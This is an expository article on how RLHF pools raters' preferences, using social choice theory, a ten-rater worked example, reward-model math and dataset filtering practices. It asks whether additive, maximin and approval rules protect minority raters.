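# Do maximin, additive and approval rules protect minority raters when human preferences are pooled for reward models?

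## What does it mean to protect a rater whose preferences are pooled with others'?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to human judgment. People compare pairs of the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or tact. It was central to the success of the first ChatGPT, and for a while the term covered nearly all the training that followed a model's initial training on text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now counts it as one part of that later stage, alongside instruction tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)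 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, paid workers still help to improve the company's models through "preference selection".

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that raters, the people who compare answers, disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such comparisons. They add that much of this is probably random noise, but two raters can also read the same two answers with full attention and want different things. Personalisation would resolve some of these conflicts, but Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that other judgments have to hold for every user at once. In those cases somebody's preference must give way at least part of the time, most likely that of the outnumbered rater.

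### From comparisons to a policy

Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a drink suggestion, one response proposes coffee and the other tea. Each comparison produces a record of the prompt, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$.

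Next, developers fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

In words, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between their rewards. With no gap the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. Fitting then means finding the rewards that minimise the logistic loss:

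$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Each comparison adds a penalty that is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and roughly equal to the gap in scores when the rejected response scores far higher. Some papers write the loss as $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)})$, which Lambert shows is equivalent. The formula doesn't identify the rater, so nine labels from one person enter the sum in the same way as nine labels from nine people.

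Finally, developers train the language model itself, the policy $\pi$, to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the responses that the policy gives, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so it measures how far the policy has drifted. The penalty weight β is the price of drift. Developers charge this price because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and unchecked optimisation would exploit its errors. If training finds the true optimum, the policy has a simple form:

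$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A reward gap of 1 between two responses therefore multiplies their odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so in practice small gaps in reward become large gaps in behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse, so a large β there means strong optimisation. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it targets the same optimum.

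### Raters as voters

On the usual reading, raters are interchangeable observers of one shared standard, and conflicting labels are errors around it. Fitting a reward model is then ordinary statistics. Halpern and colleagues argue that once raters really do hold different standards, the same calculation becomes a way of settling a dispute, whether or not anybody chose it for that purpose. (In idealised conditions it ranks responses by a well-known voting score, the Borda score.)

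Social choice theory studies such settlements. Its modern form dates from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the early 1950s. Its basic object is the social choice function, which the online textbook chapter *Aggregation* defines for $n$ voters who each rank a set of alternatives. The function maps every possible combination of rankings to a winner. In RLHF, the voters are raters and the alternatives are responses.

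The choice of function can change which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable methods each put a different option first, using the same ballots. The paper also observes that the alternatives could be probability distributions over responses instead of single responses, since a language model already answers at random from such a distribution. The voting literature calls these distributions lotteries.

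Three rules matter most for what follows. Write $u_i(y)$ for the utility of response $y$ to rater $i$.

- The additive rule picks the response with the largest sum $\sum_i u_i(y)$, or weighted sum.
- The maximin rule picks the response with the largest minimum, $\min_i u_i(y)$, so that the worst-off rater does as well as possible.
- Approval voting asks each rater to mark every response as acceptable or not, and picks the response with the most marks.

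For lotteries, the rules use expected utility instead of utility. When every utility is either 0 or 1, the additive rule and approval voting are the same. Otherwise, they need different information. Adding utilities or comparing minimums requires utilities that are comparable across people, while approval voting requires a verdict on each response by itself. Ordinary RLHF collects neither, because a pairwise label records only which of two responses a rater preferred.

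Dai and Fleisig describe other ways in which pooling raters' preferences differs from voting. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while the space of possible prompts and responses is unlimited. Theorists commonly assume that every voter ranks every candidate, but each rater sees only a tiny part of the space, with no guarantee about who judges what. The raters are also a sample, perhaps an unrepresentative one, of the much larger population that will use the model. Finally, an election only has to produce a winner, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen.

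As a result, nobody will have asked for a dissenter's view on most prompts where it would matter, and any influence the dissenter has there must come from the reward model generalising from the labels it has. Generalisation can break guarantees that look trivial in an election. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-authors showing that, for some sets of responses and raters, a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features scores one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. If unanimity can fail in this way, a guarantee for one rater in ten deserves some suspicion until somebody has checked it on the fitted model. More importantly, the survey points out that users interact with the policy, and a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them.

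### Ten raters and three responses

To compare the rules, suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. Response A argues that it is fine, B argues that it is wrong, and C sets out both cases fairly. Ten raters value the responses as follows.

| Response | Each of the nine | The dissenter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The nine raters all give the same ranking, and the dissenter gives the reverse. C is a compromise because it is everyone's second choice and fairly close in value to their first. Each rater's scale runs from 0 for their worst response to 1 for their best, and the example assumes that a 0.7 for one rater is worth as much as a 0.7 for another. Real labels would not reveal these numbers, because if raters answered without error, the nine would produce the same comparisons whether they valued C at 0.8 or at 0.1.

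### When is the dissenter overruled?

A policy overrules the dissenter if it gives vanishing probability to every response the dissenter prefers to the majority's favourite. In the example, the majority's favourite is A, and the dissenter prefers both B and C to it. A policy that nearly always answers A therefore overrules the dissenter, but one that always answers C does not, even though it never answers B.

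"Vanishing" here means that a probability approaches zero as β shrinks, since the formula for the optimal policy never produces an exact zero. Slocum and colleagues show how fast this can happen. When a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two responses, the optimal policy gives that response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, p^{1/\beta}$. If 80% prefer it, β is 0.1 and the starting model favoured neither, the majority's response appears 99.9999% of the time, and a user would have to ask about a million times to see the other one. The minority's probability falls more slowly when the split is closer. By the same formula, the response preferred by a 49% minority has a probability of about 40% at β = 0.1 and under 2% at β = 0.01. With no KL penalty, its probability is zero. Xiao and colleagues use that last case, a 51-to-49 split with no penalty, to argue that training needs some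 term besides the reward. They also find that the usual KL penalty doesn't always solve the problem. In some cases it lets a split in preferences grow toward 100% against 0%, an extreme they call "preference collapse".

Their argument also shows why "overruled" has to be defined in terms of the policy. They assume a reward model that records the split perfectly, and the minority's preferences still disappear from the policy.

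### What would count as protection?

People who say that a method protects minorities can mean quite different things by it.

The least demanding form of protection is influence on the reward, meaning that the fitted scores would have been different if the dissenter had labelled a pair the other way. A method that fails this test ignores the dissenter outright. But a dissenter can have this influence and still be overruled. In the 51-to-49 case, every minority label narrows the gap in reward without changing what an unpenalised policy does.

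A more substantial demand is a fair share of the probability. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies groups that divide something among several options, such as a club that schedules weekly meetings at times that suit different members. The authors consider it plainly unfair to pick a single outcome. Their condition of individual fair share gives each of $n$ people an outcome they like with probability at least $1/n$. They have in mind frequent, low-stakes decisions, and a model that answers the same question thousands of times is more like a club scheduling meetings than a country electing a president. In the ten-rater example, the dissenter's guaranteed share is 10%. If the dissenter accepts only B, B must appear at least 10% of the time; if the dissenter also accepts C, B and C together must appear at least 10% of the time.

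In the remaining sense, protecting a rater means putting a floor under their welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) maximises total welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor that the designer sets. It measures welfare against a coin flip between the two responses on offer, so a floor of zero means that nobody does worse than they would under a model choosing at random. A designer could instead cap each person's loss at a fraction of the best they could have had, or raise the floor to the highest level that everybody can reach at once, which is the maximin value.

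Such floors matter in practice. The same researchers estimated individual preferences for 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over language model responses, and computed how each would fare. Some came out below zero under pooled RLHF. Their version of RLHF is also mild, since the model picks responses in proportion to the fitted probabilities and does not sharpen them with a small β.

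Four policies for the ten-rater example show that a policy can meet one of these demands without meeting another. The floor in the last column is an expected utility of 0.5 on the example's scale.

| Policy | Dissenter's expected utility | Overruled? | Fair share if only B is acceptable | Fair share if B and C are acceptable | Floor of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0 | yes | no | no | no |
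| A 90%, B 10% | 0.1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Always C | 0.7 | no | no | yes | yes |

Fair share therefore does not guarantee a welfare floor, or vice versa. Either is enough to prevent overruling here, provided that the floor is above zero and the dissenter does not count A as acceptable. A is worth nothing to the dissenter, so their expected utility is $P(B) + 0.7\,P(C)$. A floor of 0.1 therefore requires B and C together to have at least 10% of the probability.

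### One rater or a group?

So far the minority has been one person in a pool of ten, but in a larger pool one person is much less than a tenth of the raters. A lone dissenter among 1,000 raters has an individual fair share of 0.1%, which is hardly different from being overruled. Individual fair share does little more for a hundred like-minded dissenters in the same pool, because giving a 0.1% probability to one answer they all like satisfies the condition for every member. Aziz and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, unanimous fair share, under which people with identical preferences get an outcome they like with a probability at least equal to their proportion of the pool. The hundred would get at least 10%. A rule can meet the individual condition and fail the group one, so "protects minorities" is ambiguous until we know how many people are in the minority.

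Guarantees for groups can also fail to protect individual members. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a floor can apply to a group if the designer replaces one person's preferences with the weighted sum of the members' preferences. If the dissenter is grouped with four of the nine, a policy that always answers A gives that group an average utility of 0.8, which meets almost any floor even though the dissenter's own utility is zero.

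Protecting a group requires identifying it first, either from membership records or with an algorithm that infers membership from patterns of choice across many comparisons. A hundred people who keep choosing the same way leave such a pattern, but a developer may be unable to tell one person's few unusual labels from carelessness.

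## What happens to a dissenting label in standard reward-model training?

Whether a dissenter's labels reach the reward model depends on how the developer collects and cleans them. Published methods range from keeping nearly every label to discarding those that conflict with the rest.

### Collecting and merging labels

In two well-known early projects, one person usually judged each comparison and the developer kept the answer. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a comparison. According to OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. When OpenAI measured agreement, these contractors agreed with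 each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without this screening, agreed 77.3% of the time.

If one contractor in ten dissents, about one comparison in ten records the dissenter's choice, with no second label to contradict it. The paper warns that aligning a model to the average labeller may be undesirable when labellers disagree. It suggests giving more weight to a minority group's labellers when a text particularly affects that group.

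Anthropic collected HH-RLHF at about the same time. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, picking the more helpful one in half of the project and the more harmful one in the other half. Anthropic vetted workers by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement with its researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time. The company dropped comparisons in which the worker marked the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. Workers who labeled more comparisons therefore had more influence on the data, and at one stage roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of it.

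Two raters who answer at random agree half the time. In the running example, a pair drawn from the ten raters agrees 80% of the time, because 36 of the 45 possible pairs exclude the dissenter. Agreement rates between 63% and 77% could therefore reflect real dissent as well as noise.

Merging several labels per item makes the data look cleaner. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Nvidia filtered its ratings much more heavily for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people rated each response on a five-point scale, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Nvidia kept the three ratings closest to one another. Its contractor removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with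 others, and a last filter removed the roughly 10% of samples on which wide disagreement remained. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for helpfulness. The researchers acknowledge that some of the differences reflect individual preference rather than misunderstanding, but the filtering removes both.

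The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Nvidia again kept the three closest labels, discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. It excluded comparisons that rounded to zero from reward-model training.

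Under these rules, the reward model trains only on comparisons where all three surviving labels favour the same response. Two labels that point in opposite directions can survive the two-point limit only if they are −1 and +1. But three labels that mix −1 and +1 average a third of a point from zero, so they round to zero and the comparison drops out. If four people answer +2 and a dissenter answers −2, the rules drop the dissenter's label, or the whole comparison if only two other people judged it. The resulting kappa of 0.89 is partly a product of this filtering, as the researchers point out.

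Some research datasets, such as Community Alignment, keep track of who chose what, but standard reward-model training pools the labels anyway.

### Why pooled labels produce a Borda ranking

If every label is kept, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda score under idealised conditions. A response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons with other responses that it wins, averaged over raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated this result for RLHF. It calls the rater's identity "hidden context" because the reward model never receives it.

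The proof is short. Fix one prompt with $m$ possible responses and make three assumptions:

- Labels are unlimited, so the data give the exact share $P(y \succ z)$ of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$.
- Every pair of responses comes up equally often.
- The reward function is unrestricted, so each response can have any score, whatever the others have.

The logistic loss is then, up to a constant factor,

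$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big),$$

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. Now raise $r(y)$ slightly. For each rival $z$, two terms change, one for the raters who prefer $y$ and one for those who prefer $z$. Together they change the loss at the rate

$$-P(y \succ z)\big[1-\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] + \big[1-P(y \succ z)\big]\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;=\; \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z).$$

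This is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$ against $z$, minus the win rate in the data. At the minimum these differences must sum to zero over all rivals, so for every response $y$

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is $m-1$ times the Borda score of $y$. A fitted reward model therefore matches each response's average win rate exactly, even if its predictions for particular pairs are wrong.

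It remains to show that a higher average means a higher reward. We add ½ to both sides to count a comparison of $y$ with itself as a tie. Since $\sigma(0)$ is ½, the left-hand side becomes $F(r(y))$, where $F(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ and the sum runs over all $m$ responses. $F$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

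If every rater puts the same response first, the loss has no finite minimum, because it keeps falling as that response's score grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues fix this with a small penalty on large scores, which adds a term proportional to $r(y)$ to the left-hand side. That side still increases with the score, so the ranking doesn't change. Unequal sampling matters more. The version that Halpern and colleagues prove allows some responses to appear in comparisons more often than others, and the Borda score then gives more weight to wins against those responses.

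The theorem means that a dissenter who labels as often as everyone else influences each win rate as much as any other rater does. This meets the least demanding standard of protection, which is that a rater's labels influence the reward.

### The ten raters' rewards

Suppose all ten raters compare only responses A and B, and nine prefer A. The loss is $-9\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is A's reward minus B's. It is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 0.9$, which gives $g = \ln 9$, or about 2.2.

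If the starting policy favours neither response, the optimal policy favours A over B by odds of $e^{(\ln 9)/\beta} = 9^{1/\beta}$ to one. With β = 1, it chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, which reproduces the split among the raters and gives the dissenter a fair share of one in ten. With β = 0.1, the odds are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, to one.

With response C, the balanced answer, included, the nine rank A above C above B and the dissenter ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits 90 to 10. No set of scores can reproduce all three splits. A gap of ln 9 between A and C and another between C and B would match two of the splits but put A ahead of B by 2 ln 9, which predicts that A wins 98.8% of the time instead of 90%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting then finds the scores whose predicted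 probabilities are closest to the observed ones, measured by average KL divergence over the pairs in the data.

By symmetry, we can set C's reward to 0, A's to $a$ and B's to $-a$. The condition on A's average win rate becomes $\sigma(a) + \sigma(2a) = 0.9 + 0.9$, which gives $a \approx 1.63$. The model then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time and beats B 96% of the time. The actual rate is 90% for both, which equals the average of the two predictions.

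The next table shows how often the optimal policy gives each response that the dissenter prefers to A, again from an even start.

| β | B, when the choice is A or B | C, when all three are available | B, when all three are available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 155 trillion |

At β = 1, when all three responses are available, the dissenter gets A 81% of the time and B or C 19% of the time. That 19% is well above a fair share if both B and C are acceptable, but if only B is, the dissenter gets it just 3% of the time, well below a fair share.

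Adding C raised the reward gap between A and B from 2.2 to about 3.3, although nobody changed their mind about A or B. This is a known weakness of Borda scores, which depend on which other responses are compared. Halpern and colleagues discuss a version that matters for language models, whose sampled responses often include many paraphrases of one answer. Procaccia and co-authors proved that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change fitted rewards. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, so the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

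Borda scoring doesn't help here, although Halpern and colleagues also describe it as friendly to compromise because a response that everybody finds tolerable can beat one that divides people. If a share $p$ of the raters ranks A, C, B and the rest rank B, C, A, the Borda scores are $p$ for A, ½ for C and $1-p$ for B. C loses to A when $p$ exceeds one half. The labels omit C's high value to all ten raters, so it can't raise C's score.

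The reward model is the same in every row of the table, so whether the dissenter keeps a share of the policy's answers depends on optimisation strength. Even β = 0.5 cuts the 10% share to about 1%, and the values developers commonly use are at most a fifth of that. Anthropic used 0.001 in its 2022 experiments and said the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. At that setting, the optimal policy's odds on the A-or-B question are $9^{1000}$ to one against the dissenter's answer.

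Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so in principle the model could still sometimes give the dissenter's preferred answer. But the KL penalty does very little to slow the shift away from that answer. Moving from an even split to always answering A raises the expected reward by 1.1, while the KL divergence of ln 2 (about 0.69) adds a penalty of only 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

### Voting before fitting

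According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each comparison and train on the result as if it were the only label. In the theorem above, each share $P(y \succ z)$ then becomes 1 if a majority prefers $y$ and 0 if a majority prefers $z$, so the sum on the right-hand side counts the majority contests that $y$ wins. Ranking alternatives by that count is Copeland's rule, another standard voting method.

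In the ten-rater example, the responses stay in the same order, with two wins for A, one for C and none for B, but the dissent no longer appears in the data. A 51-to-49 split, a 90-to-10 split and perfect agreement all produce the same training set, and the dissenter could reverse all of their own labels without changing it. The dissenter no longer affects even the reward, except on questions where the other raters are almost evenly divided.

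After a majority vote, the size of the gap between A's and B's scores also no longer reflects how the raters split. With pooled labels, the dissenter's vote stops the gap at ln 9. After a majority vote, every label favours A, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The final gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores, so setting β = 1 no longer gives the dissenter a predictable share.

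In practice, a vote usually involves about three people rather than the whole pool, so a dissenter's chance of winning depends on whether others in the pool agree. A lone dissenter loses every three-person vote two to one. If 10% of a large pool share the dissenting view, they will sometimes make up two or three of the voters by chance, and so win 2.8% of the votes. Fitting the reward model to the winning labels gives a reward gap of about 3.5 instead of 2.2, and at β = 1 the group's preferred answer appears 2.8% of the time instead of 10%. Collecting one label per comparison, as OpenAI did to save money, would have preserved the 10% on average. Paying for three labels and merging them improves measured quality partly by outvoting people who disagree for good reasons.

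### Is pooled training the same as following a random rater?

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a result that seems much more favorable to pooled training. Under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels gives every rater the same expected welfare as a lottery that answers each question by drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice. On this account, the dissenter gets their way about one time in ten.

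Their model describes each response by a list of features and takes a rater's utility to be a weighted sum of those features. A question offers two responses, and $\alpha$ is the difference between their feature lists. The trained model has weights $\hat\theta$ of its own and picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha \cdot \hat\theta)$. Write $\mu$ for the share of labels that favour the first response. At the minimum of the pooled loss,

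$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\sigma(\alpha \cdot \hat\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\mu\big],$$

where the average runs over questions. This is the same balance between predicted and observed win rates as in the Borda proof, but it now holds for each feature instead of each response. The left-hand side describes, on average, which features the model's choices favour. The right-hand side describes the same thing for the random-rater lottery. Since each rater's utility is a weighted sum of the features, equal averages mean equal expected welfare for everybody.

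The ten-rater example satisfies the equation if each of the three pairs comes up equally often. The table gives the dissenter's expected utility on each pair. Its last column is for a model that always picks the higher-reward response.

| Responses on offer | Pooled model, fitted probabilities | Random rater | Pooled model, always the higher reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or C | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
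| C or B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| A or B | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The pooled model and the lottery differ on every pair and match only on average. The dissenter sees the pooled model choose B over A less often than the lottery would, and C over A more often.

The equality depends on three assumptions. Utilities must be linear in the features. Users' questions must have the same distribution as the training questions, because if questions that are sensitive for the dissenter come up more often in use than in training, the model can serve the dissenter worse than the lottery would. Most importantly, the model must choose between two given responses with exactly the fitted probabilities, which here means β = 1 and an even starting policy.

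That last assumption explains the apparent conflict with the near-total loss at small β. Dividing rewards by a small β is the same as multiplying the weights $\hat\theta$ by a large number. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, as this number grows, the model comes to pick the higher-scoring response every time, and the balance in the equation above no longer holds. The model then acts as if a single person with the weights $\hat\theta$ made every decision. In the example, that person ranks the responses exactly as the nine do. The dissenter's average falls from 0.30 to 0.23, and each of the nine rises from 0.87 to 0.93. The dissenter retains 0.70 on the choice between C and B only because the nine prefer C to B.

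The same paper also describes a separate limit, in which raters make fewer and fewer errors. Pooled training then approaches the exact random-rater rule, in which each rater's true preference decides a fixed share of the questions. The equivalence therefore holds as labels become more accurate, but not when the policy is sharpened.

The lottery also draws raters in proportion to the number of labels they supplied. In a dataset like HH-RLHF at the stage described above, it would pick one of about 20 people four times out of five. A dissenter among those 20 would have far more influence than one among ten thousand occasional workers. These weights result from how much work each rater did, and nobody chose them as a rule for sharing influence.

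### When every rater agrees and the reward model does not

All the calculations so far let the reward model score each response independently. A real reward model computes every score from shared parameters, so a change that improves the fit on one pair alters the scores of other responses. This causes the unanimity failure mentioned earlier, which *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves for linear rewards and a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

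Their construction applies directly to the ten raters. Suppose the first feature measures how strongly a response defends eating meat, and the second how clearly it is written, with A at (2, 1), C at (1, 1) and B at (0, 0). The nine value both features equally, so they rank A, C, B. The dissenter cares only about the first feature and wants less of it, and so ranks B, C, A. These rankings are the same as before, so the best-fitting rewards are again 1.63 apart. A linear reward with a weight of 1.63 on the first feature and zero on clarity produces them.

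Now add a response B′ at (−0.01, 0.02), which defends meat-eating slightly less than B and is slightly clearer. The nine prefer it, because the gain in clarity outweighs what they lose on the first feature. The dissenter prefers it too. But the fitted reward ignores clarity and puts B′ below B. (Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of A and C so that the new response does not unbalance the comparisons. If the copies are close enough, the fitted weights barely move.)

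*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. If all ten raters shared the nine's preferences, training could keep scaling up the weights until the model got every comparison right, however small the difference between the responses. Disagreement prevents this, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair produces a large loss on the dissenter's labels. This in effect limits the size of the weights, and within that limit, comparisons between very different responses, or along common directions, influence the fit most. The tiny step from B to B′ has almost no influence. In this example, one rater's dissent about meat therefore leads the model to misjudge a point on which the dissenter and the nine agree.

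Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only majority preferences and must output a linear reward can also misorder a pair on which all raters agree. They design a more elaborate rule that avoids this by building the ranking one position at a time while respecting every unanimous preference.

Modern reward models are not linear functions of fixed features, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail for more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They recover unanimity for linear rewards by using idealised data, in which comparisons point in all directions equally and the two responses always differ by the same amount. No ordinary dataset looks like that, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which comparisons to collect.

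Greater flexibility can also increase error. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and a richer representation reduces it. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single score can reproduce, like the three 90-to-10 splits above, and a richer representation can expose more of them. On three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

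These theorems show that misordering can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, offer some evidence from data that identify each annotator. (They also note that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains a wrong value, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem.) Their method lets each response's score deviate from the linear formula and looks for linear weights that keep both the deviations and the number of misordered pairs small. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations than ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fitting. The violation count covers both unanimous pairs and pairs on which only a majority agreed, so some of the improvement may have come from following the majority more closely, which doesn't help a dissenter.

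## Does adding up raters' utilities overrule the dissenter?

The additive rule counts every rater equally and picks the response with the highest total utility. In the ten-rater example, A scores 9 × 1 + 0 = 9, C scores 9 × 0.8 + 0.7 = 7.9, and B scores 9 × 0 + 1 = 1. The rule therefore picks A and overrules the dissenter.

Allowing lotteries doesn't change this. A lottery's total is the average of its responses' totals, weighted by probability, so giving any probability to B or C lowers the total. The rule can select a lottery only when two or more responses tie for the highest total.

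A KL penalty makes the result less extreme, as it does in standard training. Suppose the reward is average utility (0.9 for A, 0.79 for C, 0.1 for B) and the starting policy gives all three equal probability. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy answers C 25% of the time, and at β = 0.01 about once in 60,000 answers. These values of β can't be compared directly with those for fitted rewards, which have a different scale, but the relative spacing of the rewards can. Standard training put C halfway between B and A, while the sum puts it 86% of the way from B to A. For a given gap between A and B, the policy therefore keeps giving the compromise answer, C, under much stronger optimisation.

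### How strongly must the dissenter feel?

Suppose A and B are the only options. Each of the nine majority raters gains $g$ if the model answers A, and the dissenter gains $s$ if it answers B. B has the larger total when $s > 9g$, so the dissenter wins if their stake is more than nine times a majority rater's.

The example's scale runs from 0 to 1 for every rater, so it assumes that all ten have equal stakes. That assumption is substantive, because the nine may hardly mind which answer the model gives, while for the dissenter the question may touch on their religion. If the nine each gain 0.1 from A and the dissenter gains 1 from B, B wins by 1 to 0.9.

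The compromise, C, needs less to beat A. If each of the nine values C at $c$, moving from A to C loses them $9(1-c)$ in total and gains the dissenter 0.7. C therefore wins when $c$ exceeds about 0.92. The example sets $c$ at 0.8, so C loses to A. Even if the dissenter liked C as much as B, the nine would each have to value C above 0.89 for it to win.

The factor of nine is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, so a hundred like-minded dissenters in a pool of 1,000 face the same threshold. A lone dissenter in that pool needs a stake 999 times as large as each other rater's, and C wins only if the others value it above 0.9993. Under the additive rule, a small group that cares a great deal can realistically prevail, but one person in a large pool almost never will.

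The additive rule takes into account how strongly raters care as well as how many there are, so it doesn't always overrule a minority. The dissenter in the example loses because nine people each care just as much about the opposite answer.

### Why add?

There is an argument for adding utilities that doesn't assume addition at the start. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum from conditions on how people and societies should rank risky prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises as follows, for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes:

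- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for everyone together, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for somebody, it is strictly better overall.

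From these premises it follows that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of a weighted sum,

$$V(y) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(y), \qquad w_i > 0.$$

If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, the last premise makes them equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. The other premises make both overall value and individual utilities probability-weighted averages over outcomes. A function of the list that preserves this averaging must be a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Mongin (1994) gives the formula, including the constant, under a weaker premise that covers only cases where everyone is indifferent.

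A language model's policy is already a lottery over responses, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem also gives the utilities a definite meaning. The dissenter's 0.7 for C means they are indifferent between a model that always answers C and one that answers B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time.

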